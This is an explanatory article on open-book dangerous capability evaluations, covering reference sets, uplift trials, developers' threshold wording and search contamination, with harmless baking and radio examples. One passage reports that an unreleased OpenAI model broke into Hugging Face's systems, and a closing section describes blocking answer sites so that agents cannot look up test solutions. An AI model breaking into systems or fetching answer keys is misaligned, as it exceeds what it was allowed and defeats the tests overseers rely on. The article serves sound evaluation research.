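# Open-Book Dangerous Capability Evaluations: Testing AI Models with Reference Materials Supplied

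## What open-book testing of dangerous capabilities is

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as producing a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. In an open-book evaluation, the evaluator gives the model reference materials, such as a scientific paper, a laboratory protocol, or a published report on a software flaw. In a closed-book evaluation, the model gets only the task and answers from what it retained in training. The choice matters because the score is often used to decide whether to release the model, and many of the people who might misuse it can get hold of documents.

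Companies that build AI models run these tests, usually before a release, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, describes the tests as a key part of companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The results appear in a model report, which some companies call a system card, published alongside the model. Good evidence protects against both too much caution and too little. Too little is especially dangerous when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because nobody can recall the copies. Under the standard, each report should therefore state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern.

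*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts tests of dangerous capabilities into automated assessments, red-teaming by experts who probe the model by hand, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not. The choice between open and closed book is easiest to see in automated assessments, where the evaluator controls everything the model reads.

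Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities with proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills as the harmful ones. No responsible evaluator has a model design a real weapon and then checks whether it works, and even a written set of truly hazardous questions and answers would be useful to an attacker who got hold of it. One test in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), for instance, gives the model a biology lab protocol that contains an error and asks it to name the single most important mistake. Spotting the flaw in an ordinary protocol takes much the same skill as spotting it in a dangerous one, though how closely the skills match is debatable, as it is for every proxy task.

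### One task, three conditions

A baking task built on the same pattern shows how the conditions differ. The evaluator presents the model with a recipe for soda bread that lists flour, salt, baking soda and ordinary milk. The loaf comes out flat and tastes of soap. The model has to find the fault and correct it. (The fault is the milk. Baking soda needs an acid to raise the dough, and ordinary milk has next to none. Buttermilk would put it right, or a spoonful of vinegar.)

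In the **closed-book condition**, the model sees the recipe and the complaint but has no documents or search. The recipe does not count as reference material because it is part of the question. To succeed, the model must have learned the fact about soda and acid in training and must connect it to this loaf. If it fails, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacked the fact or did not apply it to the loaf.

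In the **open-book condition**, the evaluator adds a textbook chapter on what makes dough rise. The chapter explains that baking soda needs an acid but does not mention this recipe, so the model still has to notice that the ingredient list has no acid. The materials the evaluator supplies are called the reference set, and the chapter is the gold document because it contains what the task needs. The evaluator may also add a distractor, such as a chapter on yeast, which looks relevant but does not help. If the model fails, the cause is more likely to be trouble reading or applying the chapter than missing knowledge.

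In the **retrieval condition**, the model must find the chapter itself, on the web or in a fixed library of, for example, three hundred cookery books. It has to work out what to search for, open the right book and recognise the right page before it can reason about the loaf. This is closer to how many people use these systems, but it makes a failure harder to interpret because the search engine may have caused it.

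The open-book gap is a model's open-book score minus its closed-book score on the same tasks. A model that repairs 40 of 100 recipes unaided and 70 with the textbook has a gap of 30 points.

### Where the terms come from

The term "open-book" comes from school exams, by way of earlier research on question answering. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBookQA, a set of 5,957 four-choice questions on elementary science that came with a "book" of 1,326 facts. The book states that metals conduct electricity, but to answer the question in the title, a student also needs to know that a suit of armor is made of metal, which is not in the book. Giving the researchers' system the exact fact behind each question raised accuracy by only about 5 points, so much of the difficulty remained. When the researchers also supplied the question writer's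 note of the extra everyday knowledge needed, accuracy reached 76%, compared with roughly 92% for people.

Two years later, in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained language models to answer factual questions with no text to consult, and named the task "closed-book question answering". They wanted to measure how much knowledge a model had stored, and found that larger models had stored more. On one collection of web queries, the score rose from 25.9 for a model with 220 million parameters to 32.6 for one with 11 billion.

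Both papers are now out of date as measures of what models can do, but their terms are still used, and the meaning of "open-book" has shifted. Roberts and colleagues call a system open-book if it searches an outside collection itself, which is the retrieval condition above. When the researcher supplies a passage containing the answer, they call the task reading comprehension. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms to hazard-related biology and uses "open-book" for tests that supply the passage. Anyone comparing two open-book scores needs to know which sense each paper uses.

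Ordinary question-answering research still compares models' accuracy with and without reference material. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that every model in a family of small language models became much more accurate when given a passage containing the answer. The relative gain shrank as the models grew, as one would expect if larger models already hold more of the facts. The gap may not close for specialist material, which appears far less often in training data than trivia.

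### WMDP as an example of a recall test

The best-known public test of hazard-related knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, is closed-book. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to measure such knowledge in models and to check whether "unlearning" methods can remove it. The first release had 4,157 questions, but the version in general use, from the conference proceedings, has 3,668 (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). These comprise 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning.

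Each item is a question with four possible answers. Usually, the evaluator gives the model the question and options, reads the probability it assigns to each of the letters A to D, and takes the highest as its choice, without having the model write an answer. Random guessing would score 25%. The model has no documents or search, so the score reflects what it stored in training and any skill it has at multiple-choice tests.

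That second ingredient is sizable, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. Some questions also don't test dangerous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reviewed 128 of the cybersecurity questions by hand and judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions.

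WMDP is a proxy by design. Its questions come from the band of knowledge between general science and directly hazardous instructions, and they cover things an attacker would need to learn on the way or topics close to the dangerous ones. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, and 122 of the removed biology questions served as a private check. The two models tested scored about as well on those as on the public set. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more sensitive knowledge, at least for two open models from 2023, but it concerns only knowledge.

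Li and colleagues write that a high score does not mean a model is unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. They treat a low score as more informative, because a low-scoring model likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help. The second inference is weaker, because the user can supply knowledge the model lacks.

Developers still report scores on the test. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 scored 90.0% in biology, 85.3% in chemistry and 90.1% in cybersecurity, which is so near the ceiling that the test can measure little further improvement. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the coding model CWM scores of 78.1% in biology and 64.6% in chemistry, and notes that these are on par with or below those of similarly capable open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with an open-weight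 model, reports a chemistry score of 62.4%, among models ranging from 58.6% to 78.2%, and describes Beam's capabilities on the test as limited.

### What a user can put in front of the model

Beam can also take in a million tokens of text at once. A token is a fragment of a word, and by the usual rule of thumb a million tokens is 750,000 English words, enough for several textbooks. Grok 4.6 can take in 524,288 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* page. People routinely paste papers into these systems, upload folders of files and connect whole document libraries, and someone with bad intentions can do the same. Beam scored 62.4% without any such material. A chemistry reference might raise the score a lot or hardly at all, and a closed-book run cannot show which.

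Developers supply documents when they test models on office work. In one legal benchmark on xAI's card, the model works through a client's files without internet access. In another test, also offline, it handles business projects that span many files. Reciting a client's contract from memory would be a poor measure of a legal assistant. Only some hazard tests supply documents. The protocol question described earlier gives the model a text, but WMDP, on the same card, does not.

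The case for open-book testing rests mostly on realism, since a recall test withholds reference materials that every real attacker may have. In experiments that support this case, O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data stripped of hazard-related text could still use such text when given a passage containing it.

Closed-book scores do provide some evidence of how much a model can help by answering from memory. A beginner may not know which papers to look for or may be unable to tell a sound protocol from a bad one, and a model that can answer from memory spares that person the search. Some practical knowledge is also hard to find written down in one place. But closed-book scores should not be read as the upper limit of what the model can do for someone with access to published sources.

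### Uplift and the inability argument

A high open-book score does not show how much the model adds, because a person might manage with the documents alone if they contain most of what the task needs. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with the other resources they would have had. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the incremental change in a user's capacity to cause harm, and argues that current evaluations rarely measure it. Suppose a home baker repairs 60 loaves in 100 with the textbook, and 65 with the textbook and the model's help. The uplift is 5 percentage points, even if the model working alone with the same textbook would repair 90. The term is used loosely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as its main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence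 does not always show.

An inability argument is a case that a model is safe to release because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. xAI reasons along these lines when it writes that Grok 4.6 falls below its safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses), "indicating limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Reflection AI makes a relative version of the argument for chemical weapons, rating Beam's effect as "Limited" because Beam's knowledge is comparable to that of other open models. It also cites outside testing and practical barriers to misuse, and acknowledges that WMDP does not show whether a model can apply its knowledge to a task with several steps. A developer who bases either version of the argument on a closed-book score also assumes that users will not supply what the model lacks. That is a strong assumption to make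 about an already-trained actor, who knows the literature and probably has the papers on file.

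## Deciding which misuse question the test should answer

Before choosing any materials, the evaluator needs to decide who the attacker is and what that person already has. One attacker might be trained and already have the relevant papers, while another has a chat window, a little college biology and no idea which papers exist. A test built around the trained attacker can give a badly wrong estimate of the risk from the beginner.

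Repairing an old radio is a harmless example. The maker's service manual is free online, but it is mostly circuit diagrams and voltage tables, so a person who has never studied electronics may struggle to use it.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

| Question | In the radio example | Test | Attacker it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the model know unaided? | Can it name the likely fault from the symptoms? | Closed-book condition | A beginner who asks the model and looks no further |
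| Can it apply a document the attacker already holds? | Can it trace the fault with the manual in front of it? | Open-book condition | A trained person, or a group with its own library |
| Can it find the document? | Can it locate the manual for this exact set? | Retrieval condition | Someone with web access who does not know the literature |
| Does a person with the model and the documents beat the same person with the documents alone? | Do more beginners mend the radio when they have the model as well as the manual? | A trial with people | Anyone who would have the documents anyway |

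Only the last row involves people. In the others the model works alone, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. A model may answer questions about common radio faults correctly but fail to follow an unfamiliar diagram, or it may read diagrams well but retrieve the manual for the wrong radio.

An evaluator who supplies the right manual does part of the attacker's work, which is realistic if the attacker already has the manual. If the attacker doesn't know such manuals exist, an open-book score overstates how much the model would help them, and a retrieval test is fairer. But when the attacker does have the manual, a retrieval test with a poor search engine can make a capable model look harmless.

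Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assessed gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The researchers trained a copy to use a web browser because browsing had substantially raised scores on biology risk tests in earlier OpenAI work. Most of the rival open models had no browser, so comparing their scores with that copy's would mix closed-book and retrieval results. The researchers therefore also compared the rivals with the released gpt-oss without browsing. To estimate what a rival could do with a browser, they tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek's open model R1.

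One person can prepare a model for misuse and another can use it. OpenAI's main biology threshold concerns novices, but Wallace and colleagues simulated an adversary with machine-learning expertise and a seven-figure computing budget. They note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already publicly available. A novice could download one without knowing how to make it, so a test about novices may still need the altered model.

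### Four groups of people

To measure uplift, a researcher needs to know how people perform with neither the model nor the documents, with each alone, and with both. Suppose the researcher recruits 400 people with no training in electronics and splits them at random into four equal groups. Everyone gets the same kind of broken radio and one day to repair it. The letters below stand for each group's success rate: P for a person alone, PD for a person with documents (here, the manual), PM for a person with the model, and PMD for a person with both. The figures are invented.

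| | Without the manual | With the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | P = 5% | PD = 40% |
| With the model | PM = 17% | PMD = 45% |

There are two ways to calculate uplift from these cells:

Uplift without documents = PM − P = 17 − 5 = 12 percentage points

Uplift with documents = PMD − PD = 45 − 40 = 5 percentage points

The 12-point figure supports the claim that the model helps a beginner who has no other source of instructions. It is the right figure if the manual is secret or the attacker would never think to look for one. The 5-point figure supports the narrower claim that the model helps a beginner who already has the manual. If anyone can download the manual, the 5-point figure is usually the right one for a release decision, and quoting 12 points would more than double the model's apparent contribution.

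Other figures in the table are easy to misinterpret. The 45% is how often a beginner succeeds with everything available. It matters for judging the overall danger, but 40 of those 45 points remain without the model. Comparing only the two extreme groups gives PMD − P, or 40 points, but that difference includes the manual's effect as well as the model's.

In this example, uplift falls by 7 points when the manual is available. Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction. A negative interaction suggests that the model and the manual provide some of the same help. Without the manual, the model can tell the beginner which part usually fails, but the manual's fault chart covers much of that. A positive interaction would mean that the two together help more than the sum of their separate contributions.

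Whether a 5-point increase is large depends on the harm involved. Five more working radios per hundred attempts would not be worrying, but five more successes per hundred would be alarming if the task were a true bottleneck in building a weapon that could kill thousands.

Reporting the success rates themselves is safer than reporting a ratio. The model multiplies the success rate by 3.4 without the manual but by only about 1.1 with it, and once 40% succeed with the manual alone, no model can multiply the rate by more than 2.5. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes a similar puzzle in Anthropic's trial on planning the acquisition of a bioweapon. Anthropic expressed uplift as a multiple of an internet-only score of 25% and set one threshold at five times that score, or 125%. That threshold makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%,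 and Anthropic's model card did not give the range.

The researcher also has to decide whether "with documents" means giving people the manual or letting them search the web for it. If they have to search, some people in the documents-only group never find it, and the model's measured uplift includes any help it gives with the search. The time limit also affects what the test measures. Given a month, the documents-only group might catch up with the group that has both the documents and the model, and the model's contribution would then be speed.

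### Whether public documents cancel out

Researchers disagree about how much a model adds when anyone can read the same documents, and that disagreement affects how much weight an open-book score deserves.

One side holds that a model with a search tool adds little for an attacker. In a footnote to their open-book result, O'Brien and colleagues write that when an attacker can connect a model to a search tool, the model probably offers limited uplift, because the attacker could use the tool directly. Ho and Berg raise a related doubt about ProtocolQA, which asks models to spot errors planted in published lab protocols. An attacker can download the correct protocol, so it is unclear how useful the ability to repair an altered copy is. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) describes a test that largely avoids this problem. Scientists wrote out protocols they had used in the lab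 and had to change several steps in any that came from a publication, so an attacker cannot simply look up the correct version.

The other side holds that documents are easy to find but few people can understand and adapt them. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes a version of this argument. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a website cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck in an unfamiliar procedure. A capable model can point to the reliable source, explain practical details that people rarely write down, and interpret a result immediately. In the radio example, the beginner has the circuit diagram but needs someone to explain it.

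The two views predict different numbers. The upper row below repeats the invented results from the radio trial, and the lower row shows what the researcher might see if beginners could understand little of the manual.

| | P | PD | PM | PMD | PM − P | PMD − PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners can use the manual | 5% | 40% | 17% | 45% | 12 points | 5 points |
| Beginners cannot use the manual | 5% | 10% | 17% | 45% | 12 points | 35 points |

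The rows differ only in the PD cell, the result for people who have the documents but no AI. The model's closed-book and open-book scores could be the same in both cases, and a trial in which every participant has the model would give the same results. To settle the dispute for a particular task, an evaluator therefore has to measure how well people do with the documents alone. That result can be reused for several models, provided the task, the materials and the kind of participant stay the same.

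The formula also shows when the footnote's argument holds. Both PMD and PD include the documents, so access to them does cancel out. The remainder is what people could not do with the documents but without the model, which may be small or large. The argument suits the questions in O'Brien and colleagues' own open-book test. They built each question from the abstract of a biology paper and asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand. PD should be close to 100% on such questions, so the model can add almost nothing. The argument is much weaker for a long research paper whose method the reader must adapt to different equipment.

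Whether public documents cancel out also depends on the reader. A radio engineer needs no help with a circuit diagram, and a trained virologist can follow a virology paper. For trained people and ready-to-use instructions, the view that they cancel out is probably close to right. I would not assume it for novices reading technical literature, where the size of the effect needs to be measured.

A third possibility is that neither documents nor a model helps much. Ho and Berg describe sceptics who think the main obstacle is hands-on skill, which people acquire only through practice. On that view, all four success rates stay low, whatever the participants can read or ask. Ho and Berg think this somewhat overstates the importance of hands-on skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. In an Anthropic pilot with only eight people, even the internet-only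 group did surprisingly well at basic lab work. A written test cannot settle the matter because it does not measure hands-on skill.

The documents' contribution counts as part of the model's if the attacker can reach them only through the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let its model consult a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. An attacker who got into a trusted user's account would gain both the model and the documents, so the relevant comparison would be PMD − P, the 40-point figure that is misleading when the manual is public. The same comparison applies if the model's search finds an obscure paper that the person would never have found.

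### What developers' threshold wording commits them to

Developers set capability thresholds in published safety frameworks, and the wording of a threshold largely determines which comparison a test has to make. Wallace and colleagues summarise OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology as "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and includes a baseline that the summary omits: "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021".

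"Counterfactual" means the threshold concerns uplift, and the baseline specifies what the person would otherwise have had. In 2021 a novice could use search engines, textbooks and published papers, so the comparison group needs all of those, and the relevant measure is PMD − PD. The 12 points from the radio example would not count towards it. A "novice" here is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so a trial that recruits people with no science at all would test the wrong population. The help must also enable these people to create a known biological or chemical threat, which is much more demanding than improving one step. OpenAI attaches no number to "meaningful", which leaves the company considerable discretion.

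A 2021 baseline keeps later AI models out of the comparison. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues give more weight to a baseline of the technology available at release, including rival open models. Suppose a rival already brings beginners with the manual to 44%, and a new model brings them to 45%. The new model adds 1 point over the rival and 5 points over the tools of 2021. If every developer reports only its model's gain over existing rivals, small gains can add up over many releases to a large increase that nobody reports.

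OpenAI also requires the risks it tracks most closely to be "net new", meaning that the attacker in question could not achieve the outcome at the same scale or cost with existing tools. Whether a risk qualifies again depends on PD. If 40% of beginners succeed with the manual alone, their success is hard to describe as a new risk, even if the model raises the success rate further.

Shorter versions of the threshold often omit the baseline. OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes the High threshold as whether the model "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The GPT-6 Astra card refers to "meaningful assistance" to novices. Someone designing a trial from either phrase could reasonably compare people who have the model with people who have nothing, and would then overstate or understate the uplift that the framework describes.

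The evidence developers use to judge the High threshold also doesn't fully match it. The threshold concerns what a novice can do with a model, but for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relied largely on four tests in which the model worked alone and the company compared its score with that of experts. No novice took part. In the test with unpublished protocols, for example, Astra scored 48.4%, against 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI reasons that novices mainly lack laboratory know-how, especially troubleshooting skill, so a model that matches experts at troubleshooting might supply it. Astra passed the mark on three of the four tests, and OpenAI sensibly treated it as High as a precaution, adding that trials with people in a laboratory might change that conclusion.

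Other thresholds require no comparison with a person. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. OpenAI applied this wording in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. A suitable test gives the model the tools and reference materials it could have in practice and checks whether it succeeds alone, without subtracting a human score. The High level in cybersecurity instead concerns removing the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. To judge that, an evaluator might count how many operations one person can run with the model, because a success rate on a single task does not measure scale.

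The biology category's Critical level uses both kinds of wording. A model can qualify by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole engineering process without human intervention when connected to the right equipment. Evidence about novices is not relevant to either criterion.

Anthropic's 2025 wording specified an attacker but no baseline. As O'Brien and colleagues quote it, the concern was whether a model could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic argued separately that the right baseline is the most accessible alternative, the internet. Its planning trial therefore gave one group the internet and the other the internet plus Claude, which is PMD − PD with the whole web as the documents. Google DeepMind's corresponding level in 2025 also concerned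 uplift to novices.

OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and Astra approached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The existing levels were still in use in November, when OpenAI rated both Astra and Sol High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity (system card quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). A test plan should therefore include the full threshold, its date and its baseline, since a new baseline could change the uplift figure even if the model stays the same.

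## Choosing a realistic set of reference materials

Once the test plan names an attacker and a baseline, the evaluator has to decide which documents to give the model, a choice that can greatly change its score. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 830 hard factual questions. Given all the supporting documents, the model answered 93.5% correctly. When it had to search for them among 100,195 web pages, it answered 35.4% correctly with a good search engine and 14.6% with a basic keyword one.

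### Collecting the materials

For a test about repairing old radios, the evaluator could build the set in five steps. A hazard test needs the same steps, plus the precautions described later.

1. Name the attacker. Write down the person's training, languages, budget and time, and whether they have a university library or an employer's files.
2. List what that attacker could obtain, by type and by route: free web pages, forum threads, library books, papers behind a paywall. Finish the list before anyone starts searching, or a lucky find will end up widening it.
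3. Have several people search independently, each with the same fixed time budget. They should resemble the attacker and know the goal (get this radio working), but not the test questions or the answers. Keep everything they save, including manuals for the wrong radio.
4. Freeze the collection. Save the full text of every page, because a link may lead somewhere different next month.
5. Record the date and version of each document, and list every exclusion with the reason for it.

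The independent searches contribute most to making the set realistic, and they also show how often searchers find each document. If only one searcher in six finds the service manual, a set that contains it represents a lucky attacker, and readers need to know that. Searchers should use only the tools in the baseline, not the model under test. Their time budget is a maximum. Chen and colleagues instead set a minimum, asking annotators to search for at least 20 minutes before giving up on a question, because they wanted a complete library.

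Evaluators should record the documents they exclude as carefully as the ones they include. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*. On 20 August 2026 they copied 124,425 records of skill files, which are instructions written for AI agents, from two public platforms. They removed 10,453 incomplete records, 48,924 with fewer than 100 downloads, 24,636 that failed a language check and 2,816 duplicates, leaving 37,596. The download threshold accounted for most of the exclusions. In a hazard test, a similar threshold could remove the one obscure document that matters, and nobody would notice without a record of what was excluded.

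Excluding questions can also make the remaining set easier. BrowseComp-Plus began with 1,266 questions. It dropped 124 because an AI model found no supporting pages, 137 because the researchers could not download a page, and 175 when people checked the evidence. The remaining questions have evidence that is relatively easy to obtain.

### What each kind of document measures

| Reference set | What it makes easier | What it hides | How to read the score |
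|---|---|---|---|
| A single gold document | Finding and choosing a source | Whether the attacker would have found it | Upper bound for someone who must search, realistic for someone who already has it |
| A full paper | Finding the source, though the model must still locate the right passage | Whether the attacker would have found the paper and the earlier work it relies on | Realistic for a trained attacker |
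| A mixed library with distractors | Getting access to the documents | How far the score depends on the search tool and the choice of distractors | Realistic if the distractors came from real searches |
| A textbook | Learning the basics | Whether the model could use specialist papers | Realistic for a beginner, probably too low for an expert |
| Unpublished laboratory notes | Practical details that papers leave out | How few attackers could get them | Upper bound, except for an insider |
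| Skill files | Planning, because someone has already worked out the steps | Whether the model could have planned the work itself | Upper bound if hand-picked, realistic if the agent chooses from an installed library |

These upper bounds are rough, because a short expert summary can help more than the documents themselves. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions drawn from recent theoretical papers. The models averaged 55.9% with no documents, 62.9% with the relevant papers, and 75.4% with a list of the concepts each solution needs. An attacker who knows an expert is closer to the last condition, so a test that supplies only papers could understate how much the model would help them.

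Textbooks raise a different problem, which is that more material can be worse. *SkillsBench*, a set of tasks that come with hand-written skill files, offers a rough parallel. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of skill files, moderately long and focused files raised scores on it by 18.8 percentage points, while exhaustive documentation lowered them by 2.9. A model that does badly with a whole textbook might do well with the right chapter, and an attacker can try one chapter at a time. It is worth testing both. (LABBench2, a biology benchmark covered later, also varies how the material reaches the model.)

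Unpublished notes have the advantage that no model can have memorised them. OpenAI's test with unpublished lab protocols, which Wallace and colleagues describe, relies on this. Experts submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52, with questions about hands-on details. In that test, the protocol is part of the question. If an evaluator instead supplied such notes as reference material, the model would get help that most attackers could not obtain, though a former laboratory employee might have similar notes.

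### Distractors, long inputs and contradictions

A realistic library contains a lot of useless material, and some models handle it better than others. When Ying and colleagues gave models only the relevant papers, the average score was 62.9%, higher than with no documents. Adding distractors lowered it to 51.2%, which is below the no-document score, so the open-book gap was negative. The strongest model, GPT-5.2, lost only 0.3 points to the distractors, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 14.6.

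The kind of distractor matters too. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added either a random document or a look-alike to questions from 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9% with random documents and by 38% with look-alikes. Models given tools such as a document search scored higher than plain models on clean inputs, but lower once the inputs contained distractors. These are 2025 models, and a language model wrote the look-alikes for each question, so the drop is probably steeper than ordinary search results would cause. Ying and colleagues chose their distractors more carefully for this purpose, taking real papers on the same topic and checking that none contained a concept the solution needs.

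Contradictory documents lower scores even more. *DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 tasks, such as identifying which supplier held a valid safety certificate and delivered every March shipment on time. The agent (a model that can take actions such as running searches) must combine information from ledgers and delivery records to find the answer. The researchers then added one plausible report that names the wrong supplier. GPT-5.4's score fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 96.3% to 26.0%. Agents often found the true records but still gave the report's answer.

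That is a harsh set-up, because the false document states an answer outright and no true document does. The result also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 lost 48 points instead of 66 in a different research framework. But contradictions are common in real collections. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites earlier work in which 25% of general-knowledge questions brought up contradictory evidence, even when the query was unambiguous. An evaluator doesn't need to invent false documents, because the searchers will find some.

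Input length alone also reduces accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance fell as inputs grew, even when models could retrieve everything relevant and the researchers had removed all distractions, though it covered only five models and four tasks. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 26 models answered questions about documents with inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. From the shorter length to the longer, the median model's accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B's fell by 26.5 points, and one model's did not fall. A model that accepts a million tokens therefore may not use them all well.

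Clutter in the reference library lowers a model's score, but an attacker can delete irrelevant files, split a long book and ask again. The score can therefore understate the risk. A developer who uses results from a cluttered library to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability should also report the score with the distractors removed.

### Skill files, hand-picked or chosen from a library

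A skill file is usually a folder with a short description, a set of instructions and sometimes scripts or reference documents. The agent first sees only the names and descriptions of the installed skills, and opens a skill if it seems relevant. People write skills for office and laboratory work, and also for offensive cybersecurity, which a later section covers.

Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, designed a test of how much such files help when nobody points the agent to the right one. Each task runs with no skill, with a skill picked by a person, and with an installed library from which the agent must choose. The loss from having to find the skill is the hand-picked score minus the library score. The researchers call hand-picked access "an upper bound, not a deployment condition", because the person who picks the file has already decided which knowledge is relevant. They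 have published the design but no results yet. The first version has only four tasks, in materials science and biology, so even complete results will support only narrow conclusions.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured much the same thing on 84 SkillsBench tasks in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
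|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Hand-picked skills, loaded or not as the agent chose | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| Hand-picked skills mixed with distractors | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| A search over about 34,000 skills, including the hand-picked ones | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| The same search without the hand-picked ones | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 20.5 |

Claude gained 15.8 points when it was given hand-picked skills that it could load or ignore, but only 4.7 when it had to search for them. A test that supplied hand-picked files would therefore have more than tripled the apparent benefit. Part of the loss came from the search, because the best method placed only 65.5% of the hand-picked skills in its top five results. Part came from Claude's choices about what to load, since it loaded all of the right skills in only 49% of attempts even when they were already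 installed.

Some of the hand-picked files also nearly gave away the solution. In one task, the model must find the days on which a set of river stations flooded. The task's three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds and supply code for counting flooded days. Dong and colleagues rule this out by requiring each skill to apply to a whole class of problems and contain no commands that directly solve a single task. Hazard tests need the same rule, because a test reveals little about the model's own ability if a file already contains most of the plan.

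The low scores also understate what a model can achieve with more effort. When Liu and colleagues let Claude attempt each task and then rewrite the skills it had found, its success rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2%. Rewriting did not help when the library lacked the hand-picked skills (38.4% before, 37.9% after). So a determined user can recover much of the performance lost to a messy library, provided the library contains the useful document.

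The size of the library also affects the result. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), another survey, describes an experiment in which an agent chose the right skill 96–98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. In *SkillNet* (2026), agents given a library of more than 2,000 skills did worse than agents given the correct ones, particularly on hard tasks. The evaluator should therefore install roughly the same library the attacker would have.

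A file that looks relevant may not help. Cheng and colleagues found that a lower-ranked skill beat the search engine's top result in 23% of their comparisons. On 37% of tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and software and hurt others. An evaluator who picks the file that looks best and tests it with one agent may therefore miss a capability that another file would reveal.

### Frozen library or live web

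If every model gets the same saved set of pages, the evaluator can compare models tested months apart and rerun a disputed result. The live web is closer to what most attackers would use, but its pages and search rankings change from week to week, and it may contain answers to the test questions.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often test answers leaked to agents through search on six sets of medical questions. In one older set, an agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. For 60 of 100 questions sampled from another set, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer. The overall effect on scores was at most 4%, partly because the agents could already answer many of these questions. Leakage could affect scores more on a test where models do badly without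 help.

The researchers also count it as contamination when an agent finds the article a question was based on. A hazard test may need to treat this differently, because if the attacker could find the article, finding it is part of the capability being tested. But pages with the test's answers should always be inaccessible, since a real attacker has no answer key.

Evaluators usually block sources that would give away the answers. Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave models a browser for ProtocolQA but blocked sources including protocols.io, a site where scientists share lab methods. Otherwise, a model could have looked up the unaltered versions of the protocols in the test. For hacking puzzles, the company had its o3 model search several times for sites with published solutions, then blocked all the sites it found. It also blocked any page containing a puzzle's secret answer or,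 in most cases, the puzzle's name. The researchers saw no cheating, but this is weak evidence that the blocks worked, because their trained model didn't try to browse 74% of the time.

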